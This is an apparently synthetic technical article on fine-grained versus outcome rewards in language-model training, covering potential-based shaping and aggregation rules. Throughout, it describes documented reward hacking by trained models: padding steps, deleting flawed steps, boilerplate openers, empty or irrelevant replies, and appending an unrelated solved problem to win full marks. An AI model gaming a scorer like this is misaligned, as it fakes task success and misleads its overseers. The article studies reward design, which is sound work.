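# Token-level reward exploitation in language models and the lessons of search engine spam

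## How a language model is rewarded, and how finely

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, based on all the text so far, including the user's question. It draws one token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Most of the model's ability comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further.

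Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the action can be a single token, a step of reasoning or a complete solution. This choice determines what each score applies to.

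In its simplest form the update moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens, and the gradient is the direction that raises this probability. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better than expected the token or the answer did. A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Feedback is coarse when $A_t$ is the same for every token in an answer, and fine when it varies within the answer.

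### Where the score comes from

The usual method for open-ended requests is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They started with a model already trained to imitate answers written by people, then followed three steps.

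1. People compare answers. A team of 40 contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts.
2. A reward model learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a number $r$, and training reduces $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between two answers matters.
3. The policy answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning raises the score. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point: each token costs $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$, so text that the starting model would have found improbable has to earn its keep.

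The method worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Because of the penalty in the third step, even training with one score per answer usually includes a term computed token by token, but that term measures drift rather than quality.

In mathematics and programming, a mechanical check can replace the reward model, giving what is called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case. For each question, the policy writes 16 answers. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against test cases, and adds an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If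 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring the tags, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a right answer receives the same +1.73, including tokens in false starts that the policy abandoned.

This crude method raised the score of DeepSeek's model from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. But if all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes this stall to how little information a single number carries.

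### One answer, four levels of feedback

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the alternatives with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The model's two-sentence answer first says that water takes longer to boil there, then gives the lower boiling point as the reason. The boiling point does fall with altitude, but water therefore reaches it sooner, so the model's conclusion is false.

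| Feedback | Unit scored | Verdict on the boiling-water answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, or sparse reward | The whole answer | One negative number (−0.35 in the illustration) |
| Step-level reward | Each step of the reasoning | The conclusion is wrong, and the reason does not support it |
| Claim-level reward | Each factual claim | "Takes longer to boil" is false; "boils at a lower temperature" is true |
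| Token-level reward | Each token | Strongly negative on "longer", positive on "lower", near zero on "at" |

With an outcome reward, the program assigns the −0.35 to the last token and zero to every other token. Until training isolates the words responsible for the negative reward, it penalizes the true fact about boiling points along with the false conclusion. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it scores the sentences separately. Claim-level scoring can also split a sentence into parts, which matters here because the second sentence contains a true statement and a bad inference.

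Finer scores also create a new problem, because someone must choose a rule for combining them, called an aggregation rule. In the same illustration, each of the two sentences earns +0.3 for relevance, the first gets −0.5 and the second +0.5 for factual accuracy, and the whole text gets +0.3 for completeness. These scores add up to +0.9, even though the answer gets the question wrong and its single preference score is −0.35. The numbers are invented and the two scales need not match, but in the sum, relevance and completeness still offset an error. A rule that took the lowest score would return −0.5.

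### Sources of token-level scores

Wu and colleagues asked annotators to highlight irrelevant, untrue or repetitive spans of text. Two annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, so the team scored sentences and parts of sentences and placed each score on the segment's last token. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the spans they liked and disliked. The model rewrote the disliked spans from left to right and was trained on the before-and-after pairs, so the feedback applied to specific spans but was never converted into a score for each token.

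A trained scorer can produce such a number for every token, but the scores may look more informative than they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common kind of reward model that gives, at each token, a probability that the final answer will be correct. It is trained on one label per answer, copied onto every token, so faulty reasoning is labeled "correct" when the answer happens to be right.

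Preference optimisation also produces token-level scores as a by-product. It trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. A token's implied score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after this training and its probability before, multiplied by a constant. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, credits Rafailov and colleagues with proving this.

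Engineers can also spread a single final score across the tokens. They can run the reward model on the partial answer after each token and credit that token with the change in score. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gradients to estimate how the reward would change if the policy made a given token more or less likely, and gives larger updates to the tokens where the planned change should help most. The weights average one across the answer, so the answer's overall advantage stays the same.

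Finally, a stronger model can act as a teacher and score each token. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the text, and each token receives the score $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{student}})$, as given in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The score is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. This practice is now common. Lambert lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the large models that use several teachers in the final stage of training.

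### Why engineers want finer scores

The main reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long output caused the result. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from the 2025 AIME. A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit of information for all those tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* similarly says that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt is. Credit assignment is harder still when a model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, an attempt averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and a single bad tool call near the start could reduce the credit given to dozens of sound actions after it.

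Better credit should also speed up learning, and early evidence suggests that it does. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward. One version received a single score for the complete text, while the other received a score after each sentence, equal to the change in toxicity that sentence caused. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores. The sentence scores also took fewer training steps, but required more calls to the detector.

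Finer scores are not essential. Zhang accepts that giving every token the same advantage works reasonably well when the task is a single chain of reasoning, and DeepSeek's results support this. The argument for finer feedback is mostly about efficiency, and it gets stronger as the text gets longer.

### When the score and the goal come apart

Every score described so far stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

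A local exploit is a reward hack that adds, drops or rewords a small part of the text. If a scorer rewards each true claim, the boiling-water answer can score higher by adding that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. If it penalises false claims, a well-placed "may" could spare the first sentence the penalty. Neither edit helps the reader. Other hacks are not local. For example, a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs replaces the whole solution.

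*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) is the classic measurement of the gap that opens between a score and a goal as a model is optimised for the score. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against a proxy. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. When the researchers sampled many answers and picked the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also eventually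 falls.

More comparison data delayed the damage. The penalty for drifting from the starting model did not raise the peak score from the gold judge and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings. The gold judge was itself a model, so the curves show one model's score diverging from another's rather than from human ratings. All the curves come from training with one score per answer, which shows that overoptimisation can occur without fine-grained feedback.

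Later training runs have shown the same pattern. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company did not use learned reward models in its reasoning training because they were vulnerable to reward hacking at scale. It used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model trained to check mathematical answers looked accurate in static tests. After about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, its rewards had diverged widely from the judgements of GPT-4o, a much larger model, and the accuracy of the model being trained then collapsed. A rule-based checker in the same study remained stable.

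Finer scores may invite more local exploits than a single score per answer, or they may invite different ones. Scoring every claim or token creates many places where a small edit can raise the reward. Scoring the whole answer leaves fewer such places, but it makes it harder to detect when a confident tone or an extra page has hidden a mistake.

People who write for the web have been scored automatically for much longer than language models have. A search engine estimates how useful each page will be for a given query and ranks the pages accordingly. The estimate has to rely on what a program can measure, such as the words on the page and the links to it. Readers mostly click near the top, so a higher rank brings visitors and often money. A site's owner can raise a page's rank by improving it, or by changing words and links without making it more useful, which is search spam. Repeating a keyword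 is effectively a local exploit, and search companies have spent decades trying to make such edits unprofitable. A spammer has to guess at the formula and wait for the ranking to change, whereas in reinforcement learning the score is used directly in the model's next update.

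## When a finer reward changes what is worth writing

Splitting one score into many can change which answer gets the highest reward, even when each score is reasonable. Suppose a process reward model gives the steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the last step really is flawed. The policy can raise its reward by repairing that step, but also by deleting it or by adding two trivial steps that score 0.95 each, such as restating the question.

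| Version of the solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Flawed step repaired | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two trivial steps added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.95, 0.95 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Flawed step deleted | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding more than it rewards fixing a faulty step. Taking the minimum rewards deleting the faulty step, and taking the mean rewards both padding and deletion. Under the minimum and the mean, deleting the step raises the reward exactly as much as fixing it.

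Under a sum, any extra step that scores above zero raises the reward, so it matters where zero is set. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from every score, the flawed step scores -0.2, and deleting it now raises the sum from 0.6 to 0.8. Padding still raises the sum, because each trivial step adds 0.45. Under a mean, an extra step raises the reward whenever it scores above the current average. Filler tokens can dilute a penalty averaged over tokens in the same way. Under a minimum, an extra step never raises the reward, and it lowers the reward only if it scores below every existing step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites training experiments in which replacing a sum with a minimum substantially reduced reward hacking.

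Deleting a wrong step is sometimes the right edit, but it does harm when the argument needed that step. A scorer that scores only the written steps can't penalize the omission. A separate reward for the final answer offers some protection, since a policy that skips necessary work will more often get the answer wrong. That reward does little against padding, because a padded solution can still reach the correct answer.

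### The bicycle that rode in circles

Researchers met this problem in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for partial progress, long before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first attempts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and retreated without penalty on the rest.

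Klassen simplifies the case to a bicycle moving along a short row of positions. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. A move forward now yields 2 and a move back yields -1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time. With no time limit, the rider can collect more reward by shuttling forever than by finishing. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip loses 2, just as it did before the bonus.

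A language model never returns to an earlier state, because its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each new token makes that text longer. It therefore cannot literally ride in circles, but it can keep writing steps that receive positive scores. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs and delayed endings. Giving each bonus only once prevents this accumulation, but a one-time bonus can still change which run receives the higher total reward.

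### Why changes in potential are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the repair its general form. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which usually estimates how promising that state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the potential is a poor estimate. Language-model training nearly always sets $\gamma = 1$, as Yang and colleagues note, and in that case the reason is easy to see. Over an answer that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

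$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. (With a discount, the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$.) The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so if every finished answer has a potential of zero, every answer to that prompt receives the same extra total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Likewise, from any state $s$ partway through an answer, the extra reward still to come is $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the policy writes next, so it doesn't favor one continuation over another. Klassen points out that this identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

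The earlier example shows the cancellation if the step scores are used as potentials, with a potential of 0.5 for the prompt and zero for every finished answer. The last reward in each row is the penalty for ending the answer.

| Version of the solution | Extra reward at each move | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.4, 0, −0.6, −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Two trivial steps added | +0.4, 0, −0.6, +0.65, 0, −0.95 | −0.5 |
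| Flawed step deleted | +0.4, 0, −0.9 | −0.5 |

Neither padding nor deletion changes the total, so the outcome reward alone decides which version is best.

Raw step and token scores include no such deduction. In text, the problem arises only at the end of the answer. Because a state contains the whole text so far, a designer can write any set of token scores as differences in potential by setting the potential to the running total of the scores. But the running total ends at 2.1 for the original solution and 4.0 for the padded one, and the theorem needs the same final value for both. For tasks of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) places only one requirement on the potential, that it be zero at the end.

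If shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can only help by speeding up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that in Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how much each action will earn, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the starting estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and a bad one can slow it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

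Token-level rewards can pass this test in another way. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) splits a reward model's score for a finished answer among the answer's tokens according to their attention weights, which measure how heavily the reward model drew on each token. This leaves the best policy unchanged because the shares add up to one, so every answer's total remains a fixed multiple of its original score. Padding therefore helps only if the reward model already scores padded answers higher. The paper's own proof relies instead on writing the shares as differences in potential, which is not enough, because this is always possible in text and the paper's potential ends at the full score instead of zero.

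### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, applied this thinking to steps of mathematical reasoning. Earlier automated process reward models scored a step by the chance of reaching the right answer after it. This measures the position as much as the step. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position can outscore one that raises it by 0.20 from a weak position. Setlur and colleagues reward the change instead:

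$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $Q^{\mu}$ is the chance that another model, the prover $\mu$, completes the solution correctly after step $a_h$. Training adds this progress reward, weighted by $\alpha$, to the policy's own chance of success.

When the researchers rewarded the prover's raw chance of solving the problem, $Q^{\mu}$, instead of the change in that chance, the policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover could still solve the problem after that line, so the line earned a positive score. Training got stuck there, and similar behaviour appeared across several runs. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, the policy wrote the correct formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Under a progress reward, the opening line earns roughly nothing because the prover's chance is about the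 same before and after it.

With progress rewards, Google's Gemma models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters reached more than 6% higher accuracy than with a learned outcome reward, and needed five to six times fewer samples. Previous automated step rewards had added only 1–2%. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one almost never succeeds, so neither one's success rate separates good steps from bad ones. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best, even for training the larger model.

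Progress rewards nearly match the safe form. Once an answer is finished, its chance of being correct is 1 or 0, so the progress across the whole answer adds up to its correctness minus the prover's chance of success at the start. If training credited each step with all the progress that followed, it would only scale up the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress. This gives the policy new information, but the theorem no longer covers the method, because a step can earn credit for helping the prover even if it does not help the policy. Their analysis therefore requires that the steps that help the prover not differ too much from those that help the policy. In practice, a trained model also has to estimate the progress, and a step earns extra reward if the model overestimates its progress.

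In newer methods, too, training does not fully meet the theorem's conditions. *TACO* (2026) rewards an agent for the change in its chance of a correct answer after it uses a tool. The paper calls its theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because the method estimates that chance imperfectly and rescales rewards within groups of attempts. *SHAPE* (2026) scores segments of reasoning by their gain in potential and uses a discount that depends on length. However, the shaping terms cancel only if the task and the shaping use the same discount. In a task with no discount, a shaping discount of 0.95 leaves a penalty of 0.04 at every intermediate state with a potential of 0.8. This penalty can discourage padding, but it does so by changing the training objective.

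Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a model to estimate how much text remains to be written, warns that the usual guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds under such changes. The two claims can be reconciled by looking at when the potential changes. If one fixed version of the potential scores a whole answer, and finished answers all have zero potential, the added rewards and penalties for that answer still cancel. If the potential changes partway through an answer, a later penalty may not match the earlier reward it was meant to cancel.

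### When the reward leaves something out

Shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so it does not correct flaws in that reward. A designer who can score only some qualities of an answer faces a problem economists have studied in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Tying pay closely to the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, for work that it could measure well. One of their examples is paying teachers based on test scores, which may come at the expense of pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

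The result assumes that the tasks compete for the worker's effort and that the worker dislikes effort and risk. It does not carry over directly to a language model in training, which has no wages or fatigue. Qualities of an answer can still compete, because length limits and the penalty for drifting from the starting model restrict how much the policy can change. A strong reward for accurate claims could then lead the policy to leave out an explanation that no score covers. But when the qualities support each other, as careful steps and correct answers often do, rewarding one can improve the other. The fixed wage also has no exact equivalent, since a constant reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. The practical counterpart is a smaller weight on the fine-grained scores.

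*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that optimising a proxy reward can make the true reward arbitrarily low when the proxy omits some of the features that matter. The proof assumes that each feature brings diminishing returns and that each further improvement in one requires giving up more of the others.

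Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. A reward that gives equal credit for each true claim has the same weakness when one claim matters more than several minor ones combined.

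Their main theorem is that when the available policies include every way of assigning probabilities to actions, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem applies equally to outcome and token-level rewards, so it gives no reason by itself to prefer either. The case for coarse scores is that they have fewer places to exploit, as Yang and colleagues argue.

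A language model meets some of the theorem's assumptions, because its vocabulary and context window are finite and its state contains all the text that a scorer might need. But the theorem also requires a set of policies that can vary in every direction, which a neural network cannot provide. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens, far more than any network has parameters, so the network cannot set its behaviour independently for each text. Skalse and colleagues show that safe and useful proxies sometimes exist for restricted sets of policies, but this does not help a designer who cannot tell whether a particular reward model is one of them.

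The definition is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, since one misranked pair is enough even if training would never reach it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward leaves the policy worse than a base policy. This definition suits language models, which always have a starting model to compare against, but it would miss a policy that pads its answers and still improves on its starting point overall.

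*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) found that optimising a proxy reward made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of experiments. These used small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The paper explains the fall geometrically. At first, a policy can usually improve on both rewards together, but eventually it reaches a limit on what the environment allows. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true reward. The fall is less likely when the two rewards point in similar directions, and more likely as optimisation continues. The researchers drew their rewards at random, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for language models.

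## Step-by-step rewards in mathematics training

Mathematics is well suited to testing process reward models because a written solution already divides into steps and a program can check the final answer. Researchers can train a model on step scores alone, then use the answer check to see whether it actually solves more problems.

DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing its R1 model but abandoned them for three reasons, described in *DeepSeek-R1*. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step. Second, steps are hard to judge, since labels from models may be poor and people cannot label enough of them. Third, a trained scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such scorers good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it cautioned that its failure did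 not prove the approach unworkable.

Later experiments, mostly on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, support the warning about hacking. They also show that some of the hacking came from the formula that turned step scores into credit. Designers can change this formula without improving the scorer.

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first trained a scorer on PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had labelled each step as right or wrong. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the scorer averaged 57.5, one point above the best process reward model that the benchmark's creators had tested. An unusually weak scorer therefore does not explain the results that followed.

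The team used this scorer to train three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The team's alternative, called PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

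Every step up to the worst one receives the worst score, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing. In practice the team used a smooth approximation, which replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

and then adds up the new scores in the usual way. The smaller $T$ is, the more of the weight goes to the lowest score. The team set $T$ to 0.1 in training.

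One solution from the training runs shows the difference. The problem was to rotate a complex number around a point. The model spent three steps planning and six solving, and made its first mistake in step 5. The table gives the credit for each step before any comparison with other solutions, with $T$ set to 1 for simplicity.

| Step | Role | Credit from the sum | Credit from the PURE formula |
|---|---|---|---|
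| 1 | Planning | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving (first error) | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step rewards are summed, an update on this solution makes planning much more likely and solving less likely. The PURE formula makes every step less likely and reduces the likelihood of the first error the most.

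When the step scores were summed, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at about training step 25. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. The model had learned to write out reasoning without solving the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply but never calculated a number.

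With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the results were much better.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Step scores only, minimum form | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

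Cheng and colleagues report the 49.3 average, but the five benchmark scores printed beside it average 48.3, which would put step scores level with answer rewards on that model. Step scores had a clearer advantage in speed, with runs needing about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The 53.3 depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other two models, the mixture beat step scores alone by a smaller margin of 2 to 3 points.

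These figures come from the best version saved during each run, so they leave out what happened later. Near step 270, the share of correct answers in the run with step scores alone fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. Every run that relied only on step scores ended this way. The model had begun to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not a solution follows. Using the minimum step score also rewards deleting weak steps, and an empty reply has none. The only remedy that worked in these experiments was checking some final answers.

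The answer checks did not fully solve the problem. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, the team kept them but doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they still ended in the right answer. By step 365, training had collapsed. When the researchers tried counting such solutions as wrong, the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed.

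### Gaming the number of steps

What counts as a step depends on the scoring software, and a model in training can learn to move the boundaries. Cheng and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. In one version of their method, they took the average step score of the other solutions to the same problem and subtracted it once for every step, so of two solutions with the same total score, the one with more steps had more subtracted. The model stopped writing blank lines and delivered each solution as a single step. One such solution gave the length of a line in a triangle as $\sqrt{545}$, or about 23.3, instead of 30. The team fixed this by calculating the average over tokens, with the maximum permitted length as the divisor, so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

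Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, encountered the same weakness and its opposite. Their scorer, a language model with 14 billion parameters, writes a short explanation and a judgement for each step, then a yes or no on the whole solution. To train it without known answers, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each sample solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then used the scorer to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 attempts at each problem.

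The team tried several ways of turning the scorer's output into a reward. In the table, $y$ is 1 if the final verdict is yes and 0 otherwise, and $k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct. $F$ is 1 if the solution follows the format rules and 0 otherwise. The value $c_j$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one.

| Exploit | Reward behind it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Solution appending | $y$ for the whole solution, with no format rules | Multiply by $F$ |
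| Step inflation | $F(0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y)$, or an advantage applied only to selected steps | A step penalty |
| Step reduction | $c_j/n$ for each step $j$, mixed with the verdict | A step penalty |

Solution appending was the most destructive trick. In one problem, the model had to work out how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, then added and correctly solved an unrelated exercise in multiplying a matrix by a number. The scorer gave the response full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, this trick had pushed the reward to its maximum, and accuracy on the test problems had fallen to nearly zero. The format rules stopped it by allowing only one answer, in one box, with nothing after it. The same trick also worked on a scorer that gave only a final verdict, after about 400 training steps, so scoring each step of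 a solution was not the cause.

Step inflation, by contrast, came directly from rewarding the share of correct steps. At training step 80, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By training step 270, it used 39, with separate steps for remarks such as the need to understand the notation. Both solutions were correct. If the scorer rejects one step in each, the longer version raises the reward only from about 0.979 to 0.990, but the advantage depends on how a solution compares with the other attempts at the same problem. When all 16 attempts have the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage as large as it would be for a much bigger difference in reward.

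Selective advantage applied the advantage only to selected steps, reinforcing correct steps in solutions with above-average rewards and discouraging incorrect steps in those with below-average rewards. It had no explicit bonus for extra steps, but solutions still grew longer. The scorer handled long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the selection came to have little effect.

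Step reduction came from dividing each step's reward by the number of steps, a rule that Rahman and colleagues took from an earlier system. A correct solution written as one step earns 1, while one with ten steps earns 0.1 for each. The totals match, but the method then subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, the ten-step solution ends up with 0 and the one-step solution with 0.9. The same bias produced the giant steps in PURE. Writing a single step also made errors easier to hide, because the scorer typically marked the first part of the step correct and the model received the reward.

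Rahman and colleagues say the step penalty fixes both problems but do not give its formula. The penalty has to discourage extra steps in one case and missing steps in the other, so a designer needs to know which of these a particular reward encourages.

Their most successful full test used the simplest reward, $F \cdot y$. The model then averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on known answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Some of the individual differences are tiny, such as a lead of one problem out of 30 on each of the two AIME tests. But averaging over 16 attempts per problem gives a similar gap, about 45.2% to 41.4%.

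This result supports judging steps carefully more than it supports rewarding each step, because the scorer examined the steps but gave the model one verdict for the whole solution. When Rahman and colleagues compared scorers on three of the benchmarks, the one that explained each judgement led to 41.1% accuracy, compared with 34.0% for one that marked steps without explanations and 33.5% for one that gave only a verdict. The known-answer reward reached 38%, but this comparison does not isolate the form of the reward, since the winning scorer had learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model and the known-answer reward used no such help. There is still some evidence for step-level credit, since selective advantage scored 44.0% on the same three benchmarks, about 3 points more than the single verdict from the same scorer.

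### High scores with almost no correct answers

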